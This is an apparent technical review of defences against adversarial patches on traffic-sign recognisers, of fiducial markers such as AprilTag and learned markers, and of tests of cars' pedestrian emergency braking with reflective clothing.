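*RED* ("Robust Environmental Design"; Yang, 2024) is based on the fact that a sticker usually covers only part of a sign. If every part were enough to identify the sign, the uncovered parts could outweigh the sticker.

Yang replaces the plain background of each sign with a grid of coloured squares, different for each class, and leaves the text and outline on top. To classify a sign, a program makes many copies of the picture, each showing only one fragment. The model classifies each copy, and the program takes the most common answer. This voting method comes from earlier work by Levine and Feizi.

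If $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are the operations that hide all but one fragment, and $x_{\alpha_y}$ is a picture of a sign of class $y$ with background colours $\alpha_y$, Yang looks for

$$\min_{\alpha,f} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\left(f(g_j(x_{\alpha_y})),\, y\right)$$

Training adjusts the colours and the model's weights together, as in Shua and colleagues' method, but the formula includes no attacker and the pictures are all clean. The theory is that fragments with enough information will resist any patch. An appendix describes a version that also trains against known attacks, without giving results for it.

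The tests used LISA, a collection of American signs, and GTSRB. To simulate the new signs, Yang printed 22 colours, photographed them in different lighting and from different distances, and used the results to adjust the colours in the pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Signs and method | No attack | Patch on 10% | Patch on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, ordinary signs, whole picture | 99 | 5 | 10 |
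| LISA, ordinary signs, vote | 82 | 75 | 63 |
| LISA, coloured grids, vote | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| GTSRB, ordinary signs, whole picture | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| GTSRB, ordinary signs, vote | 84 or 96 | 91 | 87 |
| GTSRB, coloured grids, vote | 99 | 98 | 99 |

The fair comparison is between the two rows that use the vote. On LISA, the grids added 24 percentage points against the smaller patch and 32 against the larger one. On GTSRB, they added only 7 and 12, because voting alone already worked fairly well there. Yang gives two figures for the vote on undamaged GTSRB signs. The higher one is more plausible, since the lower one would mean that the attack improved accuracy. Yang reports no test of the coloured signs without the vote, so it is unclear how much the colours would help a car that reads the whole sign at once.

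A further test varied the number of squares in the grid and the size of the fragment. These are the percentages of fragments that the model identified correctly:

| Signs | Fragment of 13% of the picture | 20% | 26% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, ordinary background | 50 | 65 | 78 | 91 |
| LISA, 3×3 grid | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| LISA, 5×5 grid | 94 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| LISA, 10×10 grid | 90 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
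| GTSRB, ordinary background | 48 | 71 | 84 | 95 |
| GTSRB, 3×3 grid | 61 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| GTSRB, 5×5 grid | 55 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| GTSRB, 10×10 grid | 50 | 88 | 99 | 99 |

Coarse grids performed at least as well as fine ones, probably because small squares blur together in a small picture. Coarse grids are also easier to print. The smallest fragments were enough for LISA's 16 classes but not for GTSRB's 43, so the number of classes may limit this method too.

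#### Can the vote be beaten?

The arithmetic of the vote is less reassuring than the accuracy figures. Suppose the fragments are squares spread evenly over the picture, and allow them to wrap round the edges, which favours the defender. If a fragment's side is a fraction $a$ of the picture's side and the patch's side is a fraction $b$, the patch touches a share

$$(a+b)^2$$

of the fragments, as long as $a+b$ is at most 1. With fragments of 13%, a patch on 10% of the picture touches 46% of them, so the untouched fragments still have a majority. On GTSRB, though, the model needs fragments of about 20% to read the new signs well, and the same patch touches 58% of those. A 30% patch touches over 80% of even the smallest fragments.

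The vote therefore cannot guarantee the high scores in the table. They depend on the model reading many fragments correctly although the patch covers part of them, and an attacker who knew about the vote would work on exactly those fragments. The attack would choose the patch to raise the total loss over all of them:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\left(f(g_j(x+\delta)),\, y\right)$$

Yang instead defines the attack as maximising the chance that the model misreads the whole altered picture. Only one of the attacks, which uses several small patches in place of one large one, was designed with the vote in mind. The new signs still scored 99% on both datasets when these patches covered 10% of the picture, and 93% when they covered 30%. That is encouraging, but a fully adaptive attack would also optimise the patches' colours against the fragments, and Yang doesn't report doing this. *On Evaluating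 Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and most of the tests here are non-adaptive.

A cruder attack would need no optimisation. Each fragment of a new sign is supposed to identify that sign, so a vandal could print a piece of the speed-limit grid and stick it on a stop sign, much as someone could move the "racer" patch to the coffee pot. If the piece were large enough, the vote might go to the speed limit, which could be tested in an afternoon.

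#### The printed signs

Yang also printed eight of the new signs on boards of 16 by 18 inches (about 41 by 46 centimetres). They were stop signs, speed limits, an arrow and a lorry warning. Yang photographed each about 50 times in different places, weather and light. Accuracy was 97 to 99% when patches covered 10% of the picture, and 93 to 99% when they covered 30%. These figures almost match the digital results, which suggests that the simulation of printed colours was good.

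The trial has no matched control because the ordinary signs used for comparison come from the existing datasets, not from boards photographed in the same places. Yang describes printing the signs but not the patches, so the attacks were probably added to the photographs by software, in which case the trial tested physical signs under a digital attack.

Yang's study did not test whether people can read the redesigned signs. The signs keep their lettering, but a stop sign with a multicoloured background loses the red that drivers recognise before they can make out the word. Of the two redesigns, Yang's changes the look of a sign more, so it first needs a test with human readers like the one by Shua and colleagues.

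### What a better model can do with ordinary signs

Before replacing any signs, a road authority would want to know how much improved software could achieve with the existing ones. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison using PatchCleanser, a defence that hides parts of the picture with square masks. The 36 masks are arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a certain size. If the model gives the right answer for a clean picture under every pair of masks, no such patch can change the defence's answer. This guarantee is mathematical, so it also covers adaptive attackers.

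On ordinary GTSRB signs with a normally trained ResNet-50, the guarantee held for only 4.8% of pictures, even though the patch covered just 2.4% of each one. This is because of the signs' design. Speed-limit signs differ only in their central digits, and masking those digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In a smaller network, a mask at the edge caused errors on about 3% of pictures, while one over the centre caused errors on 50 to 59%.

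The researchers then retrained the ResNet-50 on masked pictures, with extra masks over the centre. The guarantee now held for 60.0% of pictures, without any change to the signs. With the defence running, accuracy on undamaged pictures fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

This result weakens the case for new signs, because retraining is far cheaper than replacing physical signs. But the patch was small, and 40% of pictures still had no guarantee. Yang's grids put information about the class outside the centre, which this defence lacks. Running PatchCleanser on the coloured signs would show how many of them get a guarantee, and would largely settle the argument over adaptive attacks for patches of that size. Yang promises these tests in a longer version of the paper.

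### Aided images under attack

A pattern designed only to help a model might also make the model harder to attack. Pestana and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They adjusted each photograph's pixels to favour its true label, then attacked both the original and adjusted photographs. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the original photographs and then for the adjusted ones.

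| Model | No attack | One-step attack, 0.04 | 40-step attack, 0.01 | 40-step attack, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 68.7 → 89.8 | 0.1 → 62.8 | 1.4 → 59.2 | 0.5 → 44.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 85.9 → 95.2 | 9.2 → 57.2 | 12.9 → 74.7 | 7.2 → 57.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.5 → 81.2 | 3.8 → 34.1 | 6.2 → 71.7 | 2.8 → 72.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 80.3 → 77.6 | 6.9 → 39.9 | 4.4 → 65.2 | 1.2 → 39.9 |

The gains are large, but some probably come from attacks that failed for technical reasons. Quadrupling the limit on the size of changes did not make the 40-step attack on MobileNetV2 more damaging, even though the higher limit still allowed every smaller change. The 40-step attack also did far less damage than the single-step attack with the same limit, though it should do at least as much.

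A likely cause is that the loss on the aided photographs is almost zero. If the aid pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A better attack would use the model's raw scores, which still have a gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns about this kind of failure, in which an attack stops working even though changes that would fool the model still exist.

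Pestana and colleagues don't describe any attack adapted to the aid, and their program had the true labels. We can fairly conclude only that aided images resist a standard attack better than plain ones, by an unknown amount.

#### Planning for the attack

It makes more sense to plan for the attack while making the aid. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) does this for photographs that people upload to websites. The program attacks the current version of a photograph several times from random starting points, averages the gradients of the resulting losses, and uses the average to adjust the photograph. This lowers the loss after an attack, whereas Pestana and colleagues lowered only the loss before one.

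Moon and colleagues also distinguish between two attackers. One knows the model but mistakes the adjusted photograph for the original. The other knows about the adjustment and tries to guess what the original looked like, so as to attack from there. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) tests an attacker who tries to undo such a change, and reports that only one with full access to the defence's settings and gradients could partly reverse it. A road sign can't rely on secrecy in this way, because everyone can see its pattern and knows what the old sign looked like.

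Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, go further and look for changes that guarantee correct recognition under any attack up to a set size. Their program calculates the lowest score that the correct class could have after such an attack, and the highest score that each other class could have. If the correct class's lowest score is above all the others' highest scores, no such attack can succeed. The program then adjusts the image to widen the gap between these scores. In the three-pixel example, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.2 can lower the score by at most 0.32, from 0.6 to 0.28, which is still above zero, so the answer stays correct.

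Frosio and Kautz apply the same method to printed characters, changing the letter shapes so that a text-reading model can recognise them under attack. In one version the model stays fixed, and in another it is trained along with the letters. This work is the most similar to the two sign redesigns, and it has a guarantee that they lack. The guarantee covers only small changes made to the picture after the camera has taken it, not stickers on the letters themselves, which Frosio and Kautz did not test.

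### Replacing the signs

Neither redesign study estimates the cost of replacing a country's signs. Manufacturing and installing the signs, changing the law and teaching drivers would cost far more than the computing. At the speed Shua and colleagues report, repeating their pictogram search for 43 classes under the sticker attack would take one graphics processor about a year, or a hundred of them a few days, though more classes would also mean more pictures and longer training.

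The benefit is harder to judge, because it depends on how often attacks would succeed against real cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial sign readers commonly store the location of a sign they have detected. Both redesign studies measure attacks on single pictures, and their results may therefore be a poor guide to whether a car would miss the sign altogether.

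An authority could save money by switching to the new design only as old signs wear out, but both designs would then be on the roads for years. If half the signs were new and the ResNet figures for pixel changes applied to each kind, average robust accuracy would be about 62%, halfway between 49% and 74%. But an attacker can choose an old sign as long as one is within reach, so the early replacements may protect only their own junctions. It would make sense to start with the signs where a mistake is most dangerous, such as stop signs at fast crossroads.

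The model would also have to learn both designs for every class, and the old ones might reduce the gain. If "no lorries" is blue on new signs and black on old ones, colour is a less reliable clue. Shua and colleagues tested partial redesigns, changing from none to all seven signs, but each class had only one design at a time. A test with both designs in the same training set would need no new signs or software.

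Older cars are a further problem because their models were not trained on the new signs, so the redesign is itself a distribution shift. Neither study measured how accurately a model trained only on ordinary signs recognises the new ones. If it were less accurate on them, the redesign would make sign recognition less reliable for existing cars in ordinary traffic to protect newer cars from a rare attack. An authority could test this before making any signs.

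These difficulties are much smaller where one organisation owns both the signs and the vehicles, as in a mine, a container port or a large warehouse. The organisation could replace every sign over a weekend and update every vehicle at the same time. Shua and colleagues suggest number plates as another candidate, since economic and policy constraints may be looser for them than for road signs.

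## Printed codes and markers read by a dedicated decoder

A warehouse that owns both its signs and its robots can print a black-and-white code on each object and install software that decodes it, which is simpler than redesigning the signs. These codes are called fiducial markers. AprilTag, from the University of Michigan, and ArUco are two of the most widely used families, and their standard decoders need no neural network. Salman and colleagues argue that markers have uncertain orientation, lose accuracy at some viewing angles, and work only at short range. They cite papers from 2016 and 2019, and their own tests included QR codes but no AprilTags. Newer benchmarks make it possible to check these claims.

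### From a square in the picture to a position

OpenCV, a software library for computer vision, describes an ArUco marker as a wide black border around a square grid of black and white cells. Each cell stores one bit, so a 4 by 4 grid stores 16. Olson, in *AprilTag*, introduced a similar design in 2011. Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson, in *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, describe the current version, AprilTag 3, which works as follows:

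1. Shrink the picture to save time, and turn every pixel black or white.
2. Group touching pixels of the same colour, and trace the boundaries between black and white groups.
3. Fit four straight lines to each boundary. The points where they cross are the corners of a possible marker.
4. Work out how perspective has distorted the square, and use this to find the centre of every cell.
5. Read each cell as a bit.
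6. Compare the bits with a list of valid codes, called the codebook.
7. Compute the marker's position and orientation relative to the camera.

For step 4, suppose a point on the flat marker has coordinates $x$ and $y$ and appears in the picture at pixel $(u, v)$. Then

$$k\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix} = H\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

where $H$ is a table of nine numbers and $k$ is a scaling factor. Multiplying all nine numbers by the same amount changes nothing, so the program sets one of them to 1. This leaves eight unknowns. Each corner supplies two equations, so four corners are just enough, with no spare measurements to average out an error.

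A single brightness threshold in step 5 would fail if a shadow fell across half the marker. Olson's program fits one smooth brightness surface to the white parts of the border and another to the black parts, then sets the threshold for each cell halfway between them. AprilTag 3 also sharpens the readings, because blur in a small picture makes a white cell with black neighbours look grey.

Step 7 needs the marker's printed width and the camera's focal length, because a small marker nearby looks the same as a large one far away. For a marker that faces the camera, the distance is

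$$Z = \frac{fW}{p}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $W$ the printed width and $p$ the width in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 12 cm marker that appears 40 pixels wide is 3 metres away. A one-pixel error in the width shifts this estimate by about 7 cm. At 12 metres the marker is only 10 pixels wide, and the same error shifts the estimate by more than a metre.

### Error-correcting codebooks

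The search for squares is deliberately loose, so it misses few markers but also picks up many other four-sided shapes. The decoder has to use the codebook to reject these shapes and to correct bits that dirt or glare has changed.

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which their bits differ. A program doesn't know which way up a marker is, so the distance has to be large under every rotation. Take two 16-bit markers, A and B, with 1 for white and 0 for black:

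| | Top row | Second row | Third row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upright | 1110 | 0111 | 0010 | 0100 |
| A, after a quarter-turn anticlockwise | 0100 | 1110 | 1101 | 1000 |
| B, upright | 1000 | 0100 | 1101 | 1001 |
| Turned A, misread in two bits | 1000 | 1110 | 1101 | 1000 |

Upright, the markers differ in 11 bits. After the quarter-turn they differ in only 5, which is the smallest difference in any orientation. The misread pattern in the last row is 2 bits from the turned A and 3 bits from B, so the program correctly chooses A. This holds for any two wrong bits, because a reading 2 bits from the right code must be at least 5 − 2 = 3 bits from every other. With three wrong bits, the reading could be 3 bits from A and 2 from B, and the program would report the wrong marker. In general, a codebook with minimum distance $d$ allows the program to correct

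$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each code also has to differ enough from its own rotations. Otherwise the program could identify a landing pad correctly but get its heading wrong by 90 degrees.

Olson builds a codebook by checking candidate codes one at a time and keeping each one that differs enough, in all four rotations, from every code already kept. The method also rejects simple patterns, such as a solid black square, because they are common in ordinary scenes. AprilTag 3 measures simplicity by the total length of the edges between black and white cells.

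#### Number of codes, error tolerance and distance

An AprilTag family's name gives its number of data bits and its minimum distance, so 36h11 has 36 bits and a distance of 11.

| Family | Wrong bits it can correct | Number of codes | Cells across, with borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36h10 | 4 | 2,221 | 10 |
| 36h11 | 5 | 587 | 10 |
| 36h15 | 7 | 27 | 10 |
| 41h12 | 5 | 2,115 | 9 |
| 52h13 | 6 | 48,714 | 10 |
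| 21h7 (circular) | 3 | 38 | 9 |

With 36 bits, correcting three more errors reduces the codebook from 2,221 codes to 27. Adding bits allows both more codes and more error correction, but if the marker stays the same size, its cells shrink and the camera has to be closer. The borders take up four cells of the width regardless of the number of bits, so a 16-bit tag is 8 cells across and a 36-bit tag is 10. The 16-bit tag can therefore be read from only about 25% farther away. The 41h12 family avoids part of the trade-off by putting a ring of data outside the black border, in space that older designs left blank. The developers recommend this family on ROS Index's *AprilTag 3* page, which lists a software update from August 2026.

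Correcting more errors also produces more false detections. If a codebook has $N$ codes of $n$ bits and the program corrects up to $c$ errors, the chance that it accepts a random pattern in a given orientation is

$$\frac{N}{2^n}\sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{n}{j}$$

For 36h10 this is about 1 in 31 million with no correction and 1 in 460 with four errors corrected. (Olson's printed rates are about a third of these, and would be right for a codebook of 767 codes.)

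Krogius and colleagues counted false detections in 207,920 ordinary photographs that contained no tags, in which the program found about six million possible squares:

| Family | No correction | 1 bit corrected | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41h12, first 1,500 codes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| 21h7, first 35 codes | 85 | 1,867 | 22,266 | 165,862 |

A warehouse that used the small circular tags and corrected as many bit errors as the codebook allows would therefore get almost one false detection per picture. It would do better to correct fewer and, if a reading fails, try again on the next video frame.

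### QR codes

QR codes store far more data, often a whole web address, and usually rely on a person to point the camera at them. They use Reed–Solomon error correction. For example, suppose the data are two numbers that define a straight line, and the printed code records the line's heights at four evenly spaced points as 3, 5, 7 and 9. If dirt changes the 7 to a 12, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points, so the decoder can recover the 7. QR codes apply the same idea to blocks of eight bits and curves defined by more numbers. The standard has four levels of protection, the lowest of which can repair damage to about 7% of the blocks and the highest about 30%.

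This protection works only after the decoder has found the code. A QR code has large square patterns in three corners to help the decoder find it, and a sticker over one of them can make the whole code unreadable even if almost all the data are intact. Olson says the alignment markers of a QR code take up about 268 cells, while an entire tag takes up 49 to 100. A QR code is usually the wrong choice for a robot that has to identify a crate from across a warehouse.

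### Markers learned together with their decoder

AprilTag's designers chose the pattern first and then wrote a program to find it. In *Learnable Visual Markers*, Grinchuk, Lebedev and Lempitsky (2016) trained two neural networks together, one to draw the markers and the other to decode them. The decoder's weights change along with the pattern, so this is the free-model setting that Salman and colleagues set aside.

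Yaldiz, Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFormableTag*, later extended the method to markers on bent surfaces. Their training loop runs like this:

1. Draw 96 random codes of 36 bits each.
2. Pass each code through a generator network, which outputs a coloured pattern of 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Insert the patterns into real photographs of blank white boards. Match the light on each board, add shine, then bend and blur the picture and add noise and compression.
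4. Pass the picture to the decoder network, which looks for markers and estimates their corners and bits.
5. Compute the loss for errors in the positions, corners and bits.
6. Trace the gradient back through the decoder and the simulated camera to the generator, and adjust both networks to lower the loss.

Step 3 has to be differentiable for this to work, as with the rendered textures described earlier. In Grinchuk and colleagues' notation, the whole loop minimises

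$$\mathbb{E}_{b,\phi}\left[L\left(b,\; R(T(S(b), \phi))\right)\right], \qquad L(b,r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-b_i r_i}}$$

Here $S$ is the generator, $T$ the simulated camera with random settings $\phi$, and $R$ the decoder. Each bit $b_i$ is +1 or −1, and the decoder's output $r_i$ should have the same sign. For a +1 bit, an output of 2 adds 0.88 to the sum and an output of −1 adds 0.27. The loss approaches −1 when every output has the correct sign and a large magnitude.

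The decoder for the first learned markers couldn't find them in a picture, so a person had to line each one up with a box on the screen. Yaldiz and colleagues' decoder finds its markers automatically and processes 29 frames a second.

In a side experiment, they trained a decoder for ordinary ArUco markers with different simulated cameras and tested it on real photographs. Average precision was 36 when the training pictures had markers pasted flat onto unrelated photographs, 52 when the markers were fitted to photographed boards without shading, 81 when the board's own light and shade were added, and 88 when shine was added as well. Designers have made most unadversarial patches by flat pasting, so more realistic lighting might help those too.

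In the other experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues adjusted the markers' pixels directly, much as a patch designer does. This gave an average precision of 76 on simulated pictures, compared with 95 when a generator network generated all the markers. The network's markers shared features such as a blue area in one corner, which probably made them easier to find. A company that needs patterns for many kinds of object could also try generating them all with one network.

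#### Blur, angle, distance and bending

Yaldiz and colleagues filmed their markers and AprilTags under several conditions. The table gives the percentage detected.

| Condition | AprilTag | Learned marker |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth camera movement | 99.9 | 100 |
| Rapid camera movement | 76.1 | 99.8 |
| Dim light | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Bent markers | 44.2 | 92.6 |

The learned markers had only a small advantage on flat surfaces. In 73 photographs of each kind of marker, average precision was 61 for the learned markers, 58 for AprilTag and 50 for ArUco. ArUco markers scored 55 with the neural decoder, so roughly half of the gain over ArUco came from the better decoder and half from the new patterns. Switching to learned markers would help a warehouse little if its labels are flat and its cameras steady, but could help a lot if it puts markers on clothing or sacks.

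In *E2ETag*, Peace, Psota and colleagues (2021) trained a set of 30 markers and photographed some of them beside AprilTags in seven places, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles of up to 80 degrees from head-on. Their decoder found and correctly identified 51% of its markers, compared with 31% for the AprilTag decoder. With strong motion blur added, the figures fell to 30% and 12%. The learned markers did better at every angle and when they appeared very small, but the AprilTag decoder found more of its markers when they appeared medium-sized.

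In the comparison by Peace and colleagues, 51% of the AprilTag decoder's detections were correct, compared with 93% for the learned markers. This part of the comparison is unfair to AprilTag because they used the weak 16h5 code, which has only 65,536 possible patterns. If the decoder corrected two errors, a codebook of 30 tags would accept about 6% of random patterns in each orientation. For the full 41h12 codebook, the figure is less than one in a million.

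A learned decoder can also fail badly outside the conditions of its training. Peace and colleagues' system had beaten AprilTag in its developers' own test, but when Yaldiz and colleagues ran it on their own photographs, its average precision was 0.04 out of 100. They put this down to a different white margin around the markers, several markers in one picture and a lower resolution. A warehouse should therefore try a learned marker on its own site before printing thousands.

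Neural decoders can also read existing markers. *DeepTag* (2021) introduced one and reports that it tolerated more noise and motion blur than the markers' original decoders. *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (2026) describes a similar two-stage design, in which one network finds and identifies markers and another locates their key points.

#### How many identities a learned marker can hold

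Yaldiz and colleagues give the capacity of their system as 68.7 billion codes, which is every possible 36-bit value. A designer who uses all of them can't correct any errors, because changing one bit of a valid code produces another valid code. In simulated pictures, the decoder read all 36 bits correctly 98.5% of the time. With 64 bits, this fell to 80.4%.

*Ninja Codes* (2025) hides its markers in pictures of wood, stone or asphalt. The decoder failed to find or fully read 11.1% of the best-hidden markers. The developers then used 12 of each marker's 36 bits for Reed–Solomon error correction. This reduced the failure rate to 6.0% but also cut the number of possible identities to 16.8 million, which is still enough for a warehouse.

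ArUco markers had no failures in the same kind of test. Hiding the marker also made a phone locate itself less accurately. The average error was 3.0 cm with a moderately hidden version, compared with 2.1 cm for ArUco. The decoder read an 8.5 cm code reliably only up to about 1.6 metres, and it can read only markers from the generator it was trained with.

### A 2026 benchmark

Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *BlobBoards*, kept a learned decoder but dropped the learned pattern and the square. A BlobBoard is a random arrangement of hundreds of soft dark dots of different sizes. A neural network recognises each dot by the arrangement of its neighbours, and the program then looks for a position of the board that is consistent with many of the matches. A BlobBoard gives the program between about 200 and 1,000 dots to measure, whereas an AprilTag of any size gives it four corners.

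Pritts and colleagues put 30 markers of each type on a panel, in widths of 4, 6 and 12 cm, and photographed it from 1 to 3 metres while turning it through 180 degrees. A motion-capture system recorded the true positions.

| | AprilTag | ArUco | BlobBoards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers detected | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| 4 cm markers detected | 69% | 45% | 78% |
| Position error that half of all attempts stayed within | 39.7 mm | 62.9 mm | 4.5 mm |
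| Orientations wrong by more than 10° | 124 | 152 | 33 |
| Detected with 10% of the marker covered | 11% | 23% | 80% |
| Detected with 50% covered | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Time per picture | 0.11 s | 0.04 s | 2.03 s |

The gain in position accuracy is too large to dismiss. The detection results are less certain, because Pritts and colleagues ran AprilTag at half resolution, a setting that Krogius and colleagues say increases speed but reduces detection. That setting would mostly affect small markers, where BlobBoards had the biggest lead. The digital mask used to cover the markers also always cut across the border, which is the worst place to cover a square marker. BlobBoards took about two seconds per picture on a graphics card, while the other two ran on an ordinary processor. That may be fine for a robot arm that can pause, but it is too slow for a drone about to land.

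### Markers compared with unadversarial patterns

| | AprilTag or ArUco | Unadversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A separate decoder | None beyond the vision model, but the designer needs that model or a close stand-in |
| Identities | Dozens to tens of thousands | One for each category the model knows |
| False detections | 4 in 207,920 photographs (41h12, two bits corrected) | No published count on scenes without the object |
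| Position | Typically within a few centimetres at 1 to 3 metres, plus orientation | Only if the model estimates position; the drone test gives landing rates, not errors |
| Pattern partly hidden | Usually fails if the border is covered | The model can still use the rest of the object; no published test covers the pattern step by step |

How much the need for a decoder matters depends on the owner. A drone operator can install AprilTag's free software in an afternoon, but a marker on a bus would be useless unless carmakers agreed to read it. If they did, their cars could use the marker to identify the specific bus and look up its shape in a database, whereas an unadversarial pattern can only make the vision model more confident that the object is a bus.

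#### Are markers as limited as Salman and colleagues suggest?

Uncertain orientation is a weakness of flat square markers. From a distance, a square looks nearly the same whether it tilts slightly towards the camera or slightly away, so a program can pick the mirror image of the true tilt. *STag* (2017), a paper on a rival marker, reports that ArUco's estimated orientation varied by 11.7 degrees on average. In the 2026 benchmark, roughly a tenth of AprilTag's detections had errors of more than 10 degrees, although its median error was only 0.5 degrees. Three of the large errors occurred at 1 metre and 94 at 3 metres. A larger tag would avoid most of them. A drone operator can also tell the program that the landing pad is level, which rules out many of the mirror images.

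Markers are harder to detect at steep viewing angles, but *DeepTag* found that once a marker is detected, estimates of its orientation improve as the angle grows, for every method tested. This is because turning a marker from 0 to 10 degrees narrows its image by just 1.5%, while turning it from 60 to 70 degrees narrows it by almost a third, which is far easier to measure. Olson's simulations showed the opposite trend, with accuracy falling as the tag turned away. The simulated images were only 400 pixels wide, so at steep angles the tag may have covered too few pixels for this effect to help.

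The description "short range" was already doubtful when Salman and colleagues used it, because Krogius and colleagues had built a marker that a drone's cheap 640 by 480 pixel camera could read from 8 cm to 16 metres away. The marker consists of three nested tags and is 90 cm wide overall. The drone reads the large tag from high up and the smaller ones when the large tag no longer fits in the frame. Since range grows in proportion to size, a 2-metre version should work from about 36 metres with the same camera. The printed traffic-sign borders described earlier were tested only up to 1 metre, so there is little evidence that unadversarial patterns work from further away.

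Salman and colleagues' claim about hidden patterns is better supported. In the 2026 benchmark, covering a tenth of the area stopped most square markers from working, and Yaldiz and colleagues also report failures with covered markers. Peace and colleagues note that AprilTag's developers originally designed it to handle partial covering, but later decided that covered tags were rarely useful and concentrated on speed. BlobBoards show that failing when partly covered is a weakness of square markers rather than of markers in general.

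Salman and colleagues optimised their landing pad because of fog, which none of these benchmarks includes. They could have set a harder test by comparing it with a pad that carried a nested AprilTag. An operator could also print the tag in the middle of the pad and optimise only the area around it, using a mask to keep the tag's cells unchanged. The vision model would then take over whenever the decoder could not read the tag.

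## Evidence from roads, vehicles and clothing in use

Pedestrians and road authorities cannot choose the software in approaching cars, whereas a drone operator can choose both the landing pad and the decoder. The usual advice to pedestrians on dark roads is to wear something that drivers will notice, and road authorities designed signs and lane markings for human eyesight long before cars had cameras. Several research teams have now tested how well such designs work with cars on sale to the public.

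### Reflective clothing at night

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested whether brighter clothing or street lighting helps these systems at night. Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. All three cars had forward cameras, and two also had radar.

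The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and main joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source and so look bright to someone behind the headlights. Strips at the joints help human drivers in particular, because people readily recognise the way a walking body moves. Average lighting on the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

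The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V did so in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53. These rates combine every outfit and lighting level, so they don't measure the effect of reflective clothing.

How much each car slowed is more informative. The Honda never slowed for the mannequin in the jacket or the strips. With its headlights dipped, it also didn't slow for black clothes on an unlit road, but it slowed for both black and white clothes under street lighting. The table gives the Mazda's average speed reduction before impact, also with dipped headlights.

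| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |

The Mazda performed better with the jacket than with black clothes on an unlit road, but worse under the brightest lighting. It did not brake at all when the mannequin wore the strips. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore the strips.

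Each percentage comes from at most six crossings, so small differences mean little. The result for the strips is stronger because two cars failed to brake at every lighting level. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have looked like separate pieces instead of one human shape, but they did not test this. At least one of the two cars that did badly had radar, so radar did not guarantee success.

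They also point out that testing organisations use mannequins built to a fixed specification. A carmaker that tunes its system to pass those tests may end up with one that recognises only a narrow range of clothing.

### High-visibility workwear

Road workers also wear reflective strips, but on bright fluorescent cloth, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether that would work better. The American drivers' organisation AAA tested this later the same year in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), which compared the mannequin's ordinary clothes with a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met ANSI Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility clothing. Four cars each made five runs at 40 km/h with each outfit, both in daylight and in darkness. The night runs used dipped headlights on an unlit road.

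The table gives the number of runs out of five in which each car avoided the mannequin.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

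The totals for the two outfits are almost the same at night, but the Honda and the Malibu had opposite results. The Honda braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes. With high-visibility clothes, it gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the mannequin at full speed every time. The Malibu avoided two more collisions with the high-visibility clothes than without them.

Five runs are too few to settle either case. If clothing had no effect on the Honda, a split of three to none would still occur about one time in six. The Honda result is more credible because Kidd and Spivey's Honda, a different model, also failed to brake for reflective clothing.

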